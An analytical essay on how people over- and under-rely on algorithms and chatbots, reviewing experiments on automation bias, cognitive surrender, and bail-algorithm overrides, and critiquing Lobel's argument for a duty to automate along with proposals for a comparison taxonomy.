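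Participants imagined sitting on a school board that could keep only two of three new teachers. For each teacher they saw a written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. Half the participants read that an algorithm had produced the score, and the other half read that consultants had. The researchers told everyone that the scores were 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which source to believe. The scenario was based on Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who was fired because of an algorithmic score despite her good reputation.

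Very few participants followed the score, whoever had produced it:

| Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The differences among citizens are small enough to be chance. The difference among civil servants probably isn't, and it runs against automation bias.

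However, the design made automation bias easy to avoid. People show the bias partly by failing to look for other evidence, and here the other evidence was in the same small table as the score. At work, a clerk with 80 files to finish may never open the personnel report. It is also unclear whether the participants who overrode the score were right. Someone who believed the 95% figure had a good reason to follow the score unless she thought the personnel officer was even more reliable. The teachers were fictional, so there were no real outcomes to check the decisions against.

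Real officials also face consequences that a survey leaves out. Legal scholars worry that a judge will follow a risk score she doubts, because if she releases a high-scoring defendant who then commits a crime, critics can point to the score. Ozer and colleagues cite research on bail in Kentucky in which a lenient recommendation made a lenient decision about 50% more likely in borderline cases. They tested whether following an algorithm protects a judge from public blame. Their respondents read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then killed a pedestrian. In the first study, respondents blamed the judge about 9% more if she had followed an algorithm's recommendation of probation than if she had decided alone, and about 6% more if she had overruled its recommendation of prison. Neither effect appeared in a later sample. Agreeing with the algorithm therefore didn't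 protect the judge from blame, though judges who believe it would may still defer to it.

### Selective adherence

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested selective adherence, which means following advice when it fits a stereotype and ignoring it when it doesn't. In their second and third experiments, they gave the lowest-scoring teacher either a typical Dutch surname or the Moroccan surname El Amrani. Among citizens of Dutch descent, 12.3% followed the score against the teacher with the Moroccan surname, and 8.6% followed it against the teacher with the Dutch surname.

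This evidence is fairly weak. The researchers had predicted the direction of the effect, and a one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.042, but the usual two-sided test gives 0.083. The gap between the two teachers also came almost entirely from people who thought consultants had produced the score. Among them, 12.9% followed it against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher and 6.2% against the Dutch one. Among people who thought an algorithm had produced it, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%. These two gaps don't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that algorithms reduce the bias. It also offers little direct evidence that people follow algorithms selectively.

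The pattern reversed among the civil servants, who followed the score against 5.0% of Moroccan-Dutch teachers and 8.3% of Dutch ones. The survey went out in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk, and officials had wrongly accused thousands of families, many of foreign descent, of fraud. About a third of the civil servants mentioned the case when asked for an example of a public algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made them alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but without a survey of civil servants from before the scandal, we can't separate the scandal's effect from that of their profession or a wish to appear unprejudiced.

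Better evidence of selective adherence to algorithms comes from American criminal justice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe experiments by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which lay people followed a risk score more closely when it rated a black defendant as high-risk or a white defendant as low-risk. They also cite Megan Stevenson's study of court records in Kentucky, where judges tended to accept low scores for white defendants but override similar scores for black ones.

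Selective adherence means following a tool's advice more often for some groups of people than for others, which is different from trusting the tool too much or too little. Suppose the fraud score flags 60 claims that a clerk would otherwise have approved, 30 from people with Moroccan surnames and 30 from people with Dutch surnames. In each group, 20 of the claims are fraudulent and 10 are honest. Two clerks review the flags, and neither can tell which are correct. One follows half the flags in each group. The other follows 80% of those against Moroccan surnames and 20% of those against Dutch ones, so both clerks follow 30 flags in total.

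| Clerk and group | Flags followed | Honest claimants refused | Frauds missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed, Moroccan surnames | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Even-handed, Dutch surnames | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Selective, Moroccan surnames | 24 | 8 | 4 |
| Selective, Dutch surnames | 6 | 2 | 16 |

Both clerks follow 30 flags, refuse 10 honest claimants and miss 20 frauds, so they get the same result on every overall measure of over-reliance and under-reliance. Yet the selective clerk is four times as likely to refuse an honest claimant with a Moroccan surname as one with a Dutch surname. Telling her to trust the score less might reduce refusals, but it would not make her treat the two groups alike. Her view of the claimants needs correcting, and an auditor would notice it only by comparing how she treats the same score in different groups.

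### Chatbots and "cognitive surrender"

Unlike a fraud score, a chatbot can give the clerk an argument. Irlenbusch notes that systems built on large language models add fluency, interactivity and a social presence to the older problems of accuracy and bias. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) argue that these systems encourage "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, where someone delegates a task but continues to reason about the result, as when an accountant uses a calculator.

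In one experiment, people tried to solve seven puzzles from a test in which the answer that comes to mind first is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on about half the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer, with a confident explanation, on the rest.

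In the first experiment, with 359 people, participants without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Participants with access to one solved 71.0% when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. They consulted it on slightly over half the puzzles, and then followed its answer 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% when it was wrong. Access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%. People who had faced more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. Participants who said they trusted AI more were more likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answers.

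The second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds per puzzle. This generally lowered accuracy, although people who used the chatbot still did well when it was right. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group.

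Shaw and Nave interpret this as a partial cure, but part of the improvement came from people trying harder. On one puzzle without the chatbot, payment and feedback raised accuracy from 42.4% to 64.2%. When the chatbot was set to be wrong, they raised it from 30.7% to 45.5%. A misleading chatbot therefore lowered accuracy by about 12 percentage points in the control group and 19 in the group with payment and feedback, which had more correct answers to lose.

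These experiments give good evidence that people often accept a chatbot's wrong answers to problems they could have solved themselves. They are weaker evidence that people stop thinking, because the researchers recorded participants' answers and had to infer the reasoning behind them. People also rejected wrong answers more often than right ones, so some were checking. Seven puzzles cannot establish the much broader claim, as reported by Wharton Executive Education (2026), that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do.

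Following the chatbot wasn't obviously a mistake either. If it was right half the time, participants with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 45.8% for people working alone. Someone who had previously found ChatGPT reliable on such puzzles had no reason to suspect that hidden instructions would make it wrong on half of them. Shaw and Nave say that surrender is "not inherently irrational" and may even be best when the system is statistically superior. The case for calling it over-reliance is that these puzzles are easy to check. Adding 10 cents to $1.10 is enough to show that the chatbot's answer is wrong.

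### When aversion is a mistake

Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, point out that researchers use "algorithm aversion" for three different situations in which people refuse an algorithm's help. If the algorithm is better than the human, preferring the human appears to be a mistake, though Sunstein and Gaffe note that there may be a good reason to prefer the human in a particular case even when the algorithm does better in general. If nobody knows which is better, preferring the human may or may not be a mistake. If the human is better, people seem right to be averse.

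Proposed explanations for people's aversion to algorithms include a wish for agency, moral or emotional unease, a belief that experts have knowledge no algorithm could use, ignorance of why algorithms perform well, and a greater readiness to forgive people's errors than a machine's. Some of these reasons justify aversion more than others.

A wish for agency is often reasonable. Someone may enjoy planning her own holiday or managing her own savings, and accept a somewhat worse result. She wants something the algorithm can't give her, so she hasn't misjudged it. Sunstein and Gaffe observe that the opposite wish can produce algorithm appreciation, as when a retiree who finds investing stressful is relieved to hand it over. But a wish for agency justifies rejecting an algorithm only when people bear the consequences of their own choices. A judge who enjoys deciding cases herself has no right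 to indulge that preference if it means more defendants are wrongly jailed.

Moral unease is harder to assess. Some people think only a human should decide whether to grant someone asylum or bail. Sunstein and Gaffe suggest that this view may be a rule of thumb that evidence of better outcomes could weaken. They cite the phrase "tragedy of algorithm aversion" for the possibility that people resist algorithms most where the stakes are highest, in which case people would die needlessly if the algorithms are better. Irlenbusch allows that resistance can be principled when it rests on dignity or on duties that don't depend on results. Someone with this view can accept all the evidence on accuracy and still object without being miscalibrated, although Lobel would ask her how much accuracy she is willing to give up.

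An expert may be right or wrong to trust her own knowledge over a tool's output, and the only way to find out is to compare their records. Sunstein and Gaffe warn that she may not want to know. A cardiologist with 20 years' experience might find it deeply unpleasant to learn that a program does better than she does, and refuse to accept it.

Participants in Dietvorst's studies judged machines more harshly than people for the same error. This was probably bias, since some of them had seen the model outperform the human over its whole record and still rejected it. With less evidence, people can reasonably count a single mistake more heavily against a program than against a person. A tired clerk who misreads one form will probably read the next one correctly, but a program with a fault in its code may misread every form of that type. A bizarre enough error also suggests that the program doesn't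 work as its users had supposed.

People make the clearest errors when they rely on or reject an algorithm for reasons unrelated to how good it is. Sunstein and Gaffe describe evidence that people are less likely to follow an algorithm when it predicts a loss. For example, a bond trader might ignore a forecast because it is bad news, even though that is no evidence that the forecast is inaccurate.

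So we can call aversion irrational only if we know that the tool was better at the task, that the person had good evidence of this, and that she cared mainly about the result. Irlenbusch makes the second condition part of his definition of under-reliance, which is rejecting useful AI "despite credible evidence of performance". Few of the experiments on aversion establish all three conditions, and the experiments on excessive reliance have a similar limitation.

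| Experiments | Was the tool better? | What participants knew about it |
|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues | Yes, better than the human forecasters | Some had seen both perform |
| Logg and colleagues | The advice would have helped the professionals | Mainly whether a person or an algorithm had supposedly given it |
| Castelo and colleagues | The main measures were trust and use, which can't show this | Mainly what the task was |
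| Robinette and colleagues | No, for the half who saw it navigate badly | Half had seen it fail |
| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | Unknowable, because the teachers were fictional | The researchers called it 95% accurate |
| Shaw and Nave | Slightly, at about 50% correct against 45.8% for people alone | Nothing about its hidden instructions |

Dietvorst's studies are the best evidence that aversion to algorithms can be irrational, because the model predicted better than people did and some participants had seen it do so. The clerk with the untested fraud score has seen no such comparison, so her doubt is reasonable. If her office ran one and the score did better on claims like those she handles, she would need a new reason to keep ignoring it.

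## Comparing the algorithm with the human it would replace

An office that finds its fraud score more accurate than its clerks might still leave the clerks in charge. Lobel thinks this could be a serious mistake. She argues that we should judge a tool against the available alternatives rather than against perfection, that policymakers often skip this comparison, and that rejecting a better tool does harm, just as adopting a worse one does. She concludes that the law should sometimes allow, and sometimes require, a tool to decide without a human reviewer.

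In *Automation Rights* (2024), Lobel argues for a right to demand AI, and a duty to deploy it, when it outperforms people. In some circumstances she would forbid people to intervene at all. She complains that hundreds of bills, reports and executive orders would restrict AI, while virtually none would require it where evidence shows that it works best. One of her milder examples is Colleen Chien's proposal that states automatically clear the criminal records of people who qualify, so that defendants no longer have to do the work themselves.

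### The six fallacies

Lobel blames the missing comparisons on six "automation fallacies":

- Demanding perfection from machines. Critics may expect self-driving cars never to crash, when the useful question is whether they crash less than human drivers.
- Treating AI as fixed. People often retell the story of Amazon's hiring program, which picked up sexist patterns from the company's past hiring, but leave out that Amazon tested it for bias and never deployed it.
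- Ignoring scarcity. Headlines compare a radiology program with two highly trained radiologists working together, which is more than most patients will get.
- Giving more weight to the risks of using a tool than to the risks of not using it. Journalists question the accuracy of radiology programs but hardly ever ask why a regulator hasn't approved one.
- Thinking that the only choices are to adopt or to ban. Facial recognition is her example, because people debate outright bans more than rules against misuse.
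- Assuming that technology does most harm to the most vulnerable. Lobel says it is often simply wrong that data collection is especially risky for women and minorities, since fuller data can also expose discrimination.

The last of these is a factual assumption rather than an error of reasoning, and it is sometimes true. Lobel herself mentions Joy Buolamwini's finding that facial recognition systems were least accurate on darker-skinned women. She claims that AI often, but not always, supports equality, so neither side can assume the answer in a particular case. Crediting a tool with improvements that nobody has made yet is also a mistake, the reverse of the second fallacy. An office buying a fraud score this year should compare the current version with its clerks.

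Lobel's main example of policymakers skipping this comparison is a 2022 report by the US Federal Trade Commission. Congress had asked how AI could help tackle online harms such as fraud and hate speech. The commission advised against laws that would push companies to detect harmful content with AI, and called the tools "rudimentary". Lobel objects that the report included little about how well human moderators do the same job, or about the distress the job causes them. One commissioner voted against the report, saying it read as "a general indictment of the technology itself". Lobel's criticism is fair, but one report doesn't show how common the omission is.

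### Whether algorithms face a double standard

Philosophers have debated a narrower version of Lobel's first premise, about transparency. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, review evidence that much human decision-making is opaque too. They worry that critics overestimate how transparent people are, and so hold algorithms to an unrealistic standard. A bank manager might say she refused a loan because the applicant seemed evasive, when in fact his accent put her off. Her explanation is easy to follow but false, and she may not know it is false. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, whose research Young (2022) summarised for the British Psychological Society, think people demand less explanation from human decision-makers because they wrongly believe they understand how humans decide.

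Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, breaks the reasoning of Zerilli and colleagues into two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent. Hill rejects the argument, and the second premise looks weaker. If neither a bank manager nor the bank's program can give the true reason for a refusal, the applicant has a complaint against both. The program may also be easier to fix than the manager.

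There can be good reasons to ask more of an algorithm than of a person. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that in two kinds of situation, algorithms should meet a higher standard of transparency than people. One plausible reason is scale. A prejudiced bank manager affects the customers of her branch, but a fault in the bank's program affects every applicant, so the bank should spend far more on inspecting the program than on inspecting any one manager. Lobel could accept this, since she objects to rejecting a tool because it is imperfect, and a bank can inspect a program closely and still use it.

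In *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, Coglianese and Lai (2022) extend the comparison to government as a whole. They argue that government already runs on algorithms, both in its officials' brains and in its procedures for collective decisions, and that these may be more complex and easier to abuse than digital ones. They are more cautious than Lobel, though, and advise officials to consider case by case whether a task meets the basic preconditions for machine learning and whether the tool would demonstrably improve on the status quo. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to replace the human. Their test covers only when an office is allowed to automate, whereas Lobel wants to specify when automation is required.

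### Which alternative to compare with

A tool can be better than one alternative and worse than another. Suppose a fraud score classifies 80 of every 100 claims correctly. It is more accurate than the office's current clerks, who get 70 right, but less accurate than a panel of two senior clerks, which would get 88 right, or a newer score from a different supplier, which would get 84 right.

The office may still be right to use the score if the panel has time for only one claim in 20, which is Lobel's point about scarcity. But if the office could train more senior clerks and would rather not pay for them, the scarcity is partly its own choice. If it compared the score only with its present staff, it would leave out the option of training more.

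Doing nothing is sometimes the hardest alternative to beat. If only 10 of the 100 claims are fraudulent, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, an office that pays every claim without checking is right 90 times, more often than the clerks, the panel or either score. So Lobel's first premise is correct, but it favours automation only when the tool beats the best alternative the office could afford. Coglianese and Lai's test is easier to pass because the tool only has to improve on the status quo.

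### Lobel's examples of superior machines

Lobel's own examples don't always make the comparison she asks for. In *Automation Rights* she writes that, according to the US road safety agency, 94% of serious crashes are due to human error, and that automated vehicles could dramatically lower this statistic. Even if the figure is accurate, it is a share of crashes, not a crash rate. People drive almost all the vehicles on the road, so they make almost all the driving errors. If machines replaced every driver, the share due to human driving error would fall to zero even if the number of crashes doubled. To know whether automated vehicles are safer, we need to compare their crashes per mile with those of human drivers on similar roads and in similar weather.

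She also says the evidence shows that shifting to tools like COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, reduces overall racial bias. The COMPAS research in her 2023 article supports a weaker claim. She describes experiments in which people predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS did, and argues that these overstated people's ability because participants learned along the way how accurate they were. That objection is reasonable, since a sentencing judge may wait years for such feedback, but it concerns accuracy, not racial bias. Bias in court also depends on whether judges respond to the same score in the same way for black and white defendants.

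Lobel's aviation example comes closer to supporting her argument. Under rules for "reduced vertical separation", aircraft may fly only 1,000 feet apart vertically if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is flying. Lobel calls these "humans-out-of-the-loop rules". By her own account, though, the pilots undergo special training and then give up the controls. They are still in the cockpit. The rule shows that regulators will require a machine for a narrow task on certified equipment, in this case holding a precise altitude, but not that they have accepted an aircraft without a pilot.

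None of this refutes her third premise. If a tool is better than every affordable alternative, not using it harms the people it could have helped, and they may never find out. For example, a patient whose cancer was missed will probably not know that a better program existed and would have caught it.

### What an error rate leaves out

A tool can make fewer mistakes than people and still do more harm, because its mistakes may affect the same people every time. Suppose 1,000 people who deserve a loan each apply to three banks, and human loan officers at each bank wrongly refuse 10% of them. If the officers' mistakes are unrelated, all three banks refuse only about one of the 1,000. Now suppose all three banks buy the same program, which wrongly refuses 6%. Each bank makes 40% fewer mistakes, but the same 60 people can't borrow from any of them.

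Real loan officers share prejudices, so their mistakes overlap and the true difference would be smaller. Software's makers can also correct it, an advantage that Lobel stresses. One update could help all 60 applicants, whereas retraining thousands of loan officers would take years. But somebody has to notice the fault first, and an applicant whom every bank refuses may conclude that the banks are right.

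Another objection is that nobody can hold a program responsible. When a clerk wrongly stops a payment, the claimant can demand her reasons and her manager can discipline her. Liability is one of the six dimensions on which Lobel wants to compare people and machines. But keeping a person in charge does not guarantee accountability. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright thinks this may be because a recommendation reduces the judge's liability for mistakes. If so, the judge is still formally responsible but has less reason to be careful.

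Some people want a human to hear their case even if that makes the decision less accurate. Lobel acknowledges that judges play a performative role as well as deciding cases, but she asks people who hold such values to state what would be lost by upholding them. This is a sensible rule for public debate, provided it applies to both sides. An office that replaces hearings with a score should say what claimants have lost as well as how many errors it has avoided. Someone who thinks a hearing is a right may answer that no benefit justifies taking it away, but she can still be honest about the drawbacks of keeping it.

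A realistic comparison should also consider how much people are actually heard now. In the American city that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied (discussed below), defendants appear by video from jail. The judge typically asks them no questions, the hearing generally lasts less than five minutes, and the judge has usually decided beforehand from a written report. Replacing the judge with an algorithm would therefore take away little of these defendants' chance to be heard. A proper hearing might give them a great deal, but it is a third option that the city would have to fund.

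The most serious objection to Lobel's comparison is that a tool may outperform humans on what we can measure while serving our actual goals less well. Courthouse News reports that the MIT economist Ashesh Rambachan analysed 758,027 pretrial decisions in New York City and found that replacing the judges with algorithms would make predictions of whether someone returns to court 20% more accurate. Rambachan stresses that the outcome would not necessarily be better, because that depends on the justice system's goals. Lobel partly anticipates this objection, since she would mandate automation only where it serves "agreed upon goals". But people who agree on a goal such as public safety may still disagree about whether any available number measures it.

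### People and tools together

In some of Lobel's success stories, people use an algorithm rather than being replaced by one. She cites a study by Amit Haim in which algorithms improved the work of caseworkers investigating child abuse or neglect. Such cases suggest adding a third option to the comparison, a person working with the algorithm.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. The differences were converted into standard deviations so that different measures of performance could be pooled. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23.

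The average combines two opposite patterns. When people were better than the AI at the task, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. The same researchers had run two of the tasks with the same interface and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
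| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's answer. The clerk with the 100 claims, for example, could beat the tool only by recognising some of its mistakes.

The type of task mattered too. Combining people with AI lowered performance by 0.27 when the task was to choose between set options, as most automated decision tools in government do. When the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, combining them raised performance by 0.19, although that gain could be due to chance.

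These results come from experiments, which may not resemble working life. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, and only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task. The baseline is also slightly too hard to beat, because the winner of each experiment is picked after the results are in, and luck makes it look a little better than it is. This bias probably doesn't explain the losses of 0.54 where the AI was better.

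Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. The pattern was the same:

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis (generative AI only) |
|---|---|---|
| Together, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Together, against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Results behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

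The margins of error overlap, so we can't conclude that combinations have become worse. Some of the data may also be wrong, because AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The newer analysis qualifies the older one in two ways. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, though they had made no significant difference in 2024. Dividing the task between person and AI was associated with better results on both comparisons, but neither association shows cause and effect.

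Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 analysis included the AI working alone. The other experiments could show whether AI helped people, but not whether adding a person improved on the AI's own performance. Lobel accuses critics of failing to compare AI with humans. Most of these researchers left out a different comparison, between the AI alone and the AI with a human reviewer. An office needs that comparison to decide whether a reviewer is worth having.

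California's legislators had to guess at the answer when they passed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a human safety operator in self-driving trucks. The governor vetoed both. Supporters wanted to protect truckers' jobs as well as safety. Lobel says that jobs and safety are separate questions, and that an operator who can override the truck might make it less safe. The experiments partly support her if the truck drives better than the operator, but few of them involved anything like driving, so only a trial with trucks could settle whether an operator makes them safer.

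### Judges who override a bail algorithm

The best evidence from outside the laboratory concerns bail. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. The law directed judges to release most defendants while minimising misconduct, defined as failing to appear in court or being arrested for a new crime. Judges could override the algorithm and did so in 18% of cases, rejecting 12% of its release recommendations and 54% of its detention recommendations.

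Angelova and her colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because a judge who releases fewer people will usually see less misconduct. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the city had instead released the 80 with the lowest risk scores.

Some of those 80 were people the judge had jailed, and nobody could observe what they would have done if free. To get around this, the researchers relied on the court's close-to-random assignment of cases, which meant that strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. Among defendants with low risk scores, a lenient judge released nearly everyone, so the researchers could use her cases to estimate how a strict judge's detainees with similar scores would have behaved. They extended this pattern to estimate what would happen if judges released everyone below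 a given score. Several other estimation methods gave similar results.

Compared with the algorithm at the same release rate, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 24 extra cases for every 1,000 people released. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10%, roughly six judges, did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

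The good and bad judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money problems, while the worse ones said they gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also overreacted to vivid events. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became much more likely to jail low-risk defendants in other cases.

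Angelova and colleagues had a better measure of the goal than most studies, because the law defined it narrowly. They also got similar results when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only arrests for violence. But if police arrest people more readily in some neighbourhoods, an algorithm could become better at predicting arrests without becoming better at predicting crime. These judges also usually decided before the hearing, so we can't tell from the study how well they would have done after talking to the defendant.

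The findings have held up so far. Angelova and colleagues reported the same split between 90% and 10% of judges in the version the *Review of Economic Studies* accepted in 2025. Rambachan, using different methods in New York, found that at least 32% of judges made decisions inconsistent with the best use of their information. The two studies' percentages measure different things, so they don't conflict.

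Harvard Gazette's *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes a working paper with the opposite result. Kosuke Imai, James Greiner and others compared one judge's decisions with and without an algorithm. The algorithm didn't make the judge more accurate, and on its own it did worse than the judge. This judge may have resembled the best 10% in the other city, or the algorithm may have been weaker, but we can't tell from only one judge. Either way, an algorithm that does better than most judges in one court may do worse than the judge in another.

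Public pressure on judges to take the algorithm more seriously doesn't seem to help. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed.

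### From permission to duty

Someone who accepts all three of Lobel's premises could still resist her conclusion. The bail study supports letting the algorithm decide in that city, if people accept the study's definition of misconduct. It gives less support to a law that forbids overrides, because such a law would also stop the few judges who improve on the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single policy on human oversight suits every setting, since the effect depends on the skill of the people involved. A court could let only judges whose records show that they override the algorithm well continue to do so. This form of partial automation would require the court to keep measuring its judges' performance.

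A duty to automate can also become outdated when the tool or the people who use it change. A fraud score that outperforms the clerks this year may do worse than they do after the benefit rules change, and a statute requiring the score would then require the worse option until legislators amended it. Lobel suggests more flexible approaches. A regulator could require automation once a system proves safer, or courts could treat the best available technology as part of the ordinary standard of care, so that a hospital might be negligent for not using it. The second approach would let the duty change with the evidence, but a hospital might not learn what its duty was until a patient sued.

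The case for a duty is strongest when, as in Chien's example, the state has already decided who qualifies and the tool only has to find them. A program that clears the record of someone who meets the legal conditions is carrying out the law, and officials can check its work against those conditions. Bail is a harder case because the right answer depends on a prediction, and it is harder still if people disagree about what to predict.

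Lobel accepts that a duty to automate would need more robust methods for comparing people with machines and for monitoring both afterwards. She calls the lack of these methods the human-AI trust gap. Until they exist, a legislature that imposed the duty would often have no agreed way to tell whether the tool justified it.

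## What a common taxonomy of automation tradeoffs would need

A legislature in that position needs common terms for the comparison, and Lobel starts to develop them in *Automation Rights*. Her proposed "comparative matrix" compares a machine with a human on at least six axes: performance, scalability and access, opacity, traceability of failures, prospects for improvement, and liability. She objects that the EU's AI Act contains no principles for such a comparison. But her essay gives each axis only a line and doesn't explain how to measure it.

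### Measuring both sides

For the office with the fraud score, the measurements might look like this:

| Axis | The fraud score | The clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Errors of each kind on claims that investigators have checked independently | The same, on the same claims |
| Scalability and access | Cost and waiting time per claim as numbers grow | The same, plus claims nobody has time to read |
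| Opacity | Whether changing the stated reason for a flag changes the score | Whether changing the stated reason changes what clerks decide |
| Traceability | Share of deliberately planted errors that the office finds, and how long it takes | The same |
| Improvement | Change in error rates after an update | Change in error rates after training |
| Liability | Who compensates a wrongly refused claimant, how often and how soon | The same |

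Lobel's performance axis combines accuracy, consistency, safety and speed. An office should report these separately, because a program may be more consistent than its clerks and still make more mistakes.

Opacity is the hardest axis to measure fairly, because a clerk can always give a reason for a decision and a program often can't. The office could test whether the clerks' reasons are true. Suppose clerks say they refer a certain kind of claim to investigators because a payslip is missing. The office gives half of them a file without the payslip and the other half the same file with it. If both halves refer the claim equally often, the missing payslip wasn't the reason. The office can run the same two files through the scoring program in seconds.

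### Seven additions

Lobel's "at least" leaves room for more axes, and I think the matrix needs seven more entries.

The taxonomy should state what the algorithm is compared with, and use the same comparator in every row. Lobel's first axis specifies current human performance, but the other five refer only to a human. An advocate for the fraud score could therefore compare its accuracy with a tired junior clerk's and its cost with a senior panel's, even though no real office has staff who are both that inaccurate and that expensive.

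The matrix should also give the tool's version and the date of the evidence, because results can differ between versions of the same program. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran 117,709 Norwegian breast screening examinations through two versions of Transpara, a commercial program that scores each one from 1 to 10 for risk of cancer. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the newer version to 93.5%. Among 200 women whose cancers were found only after screening had missed them, the number whose earlier images got the top score went from 90 to 89, but 23 cancers had risen to the top score and 24 had dropped out of it. The newer version also gave the top score to 963 of the 3,071 examinations that had led to a false alarm, up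 from 774.

A third entry is who bears each error. When the score flags an honest claim, the claimant may be unable to pay her rent, whereas all taxpayers share the cost of a missed fraud. The cost-weighted thresholds discussed earlier show when to act on a flag, but not whether the people harmed by the mistakes are the ones who benefit.

Errors also differ in how easily someone can undo them. Suppose a program wrongly stops 60 payments, and the office restores each within two days. Claimants go without money for a total of 120 days. If clerks wrongly stop only 20 payments but take 90 days to hear each appeal, the total is 1,800 days. So the matrix should include the time from error to correction and the share of wronged people who appeal.

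The example of three banks with the same program showed why it matters whether errors fall on the same people. Whether a human reviewer is worth having also depends on how much the reviewer's errors overlap with the program's. If each misses 10% of frauds, only 1% get past both when their misses are unrelated, but 10% do when they miss the same ones. The office can't distinguish these cases from the separate error rates, so it has to compare the mistakes claim by claim.

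Whether the user can check an output often depends on its form. A clerk who reads that a claimant has registered at two addresses can look both up in a minute. If the program gave her only a risk score of 0.7, she would have to repeat the whole investigation. An office could measure how long checking takes and how many wrong outputs its clerks catch.

The last addition is loss of human skill. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) lists "capability erosion" as one of six risks that recur when people work with AI in fields from journalism to defence. It synthesises other people's research and leaves its own model for others to test, so it's better evidence that the concern is widespread than of how fast skills fade. An office could measure the loss by having clerks decide some claims each month without the score. Otherwise, in five years it may compare a new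 score with records that overstate how well its clerks now decide claims.

### What existing classifications cover

Several groups have already classified automation, mostly by how much of the work the machine does. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this approach to Sheridan and Verplank, who devised a ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work. The scale runs from a person doing everything to a computer that decides and acts on its own and ignores the person.

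In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split the task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each to a different degree. The fraud score, for example, automates much of the analysis and none of the action. The three researchers also proposed judging a design by its effects on the operator, including loss of skill, and by the machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors. Human-factors researchers had therefore identified some of the entries missing from Lobel's list more than twenty years before she wrote it.

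The SAE driving levels, from 0 to 5, specify who drives and who must take over when the system reaches its limits. Unlike most schemes, they have become common terms for engineers and regulators. But they don't rank cars by safety, so a Level 4 car could crash more often than a Level 2 car.

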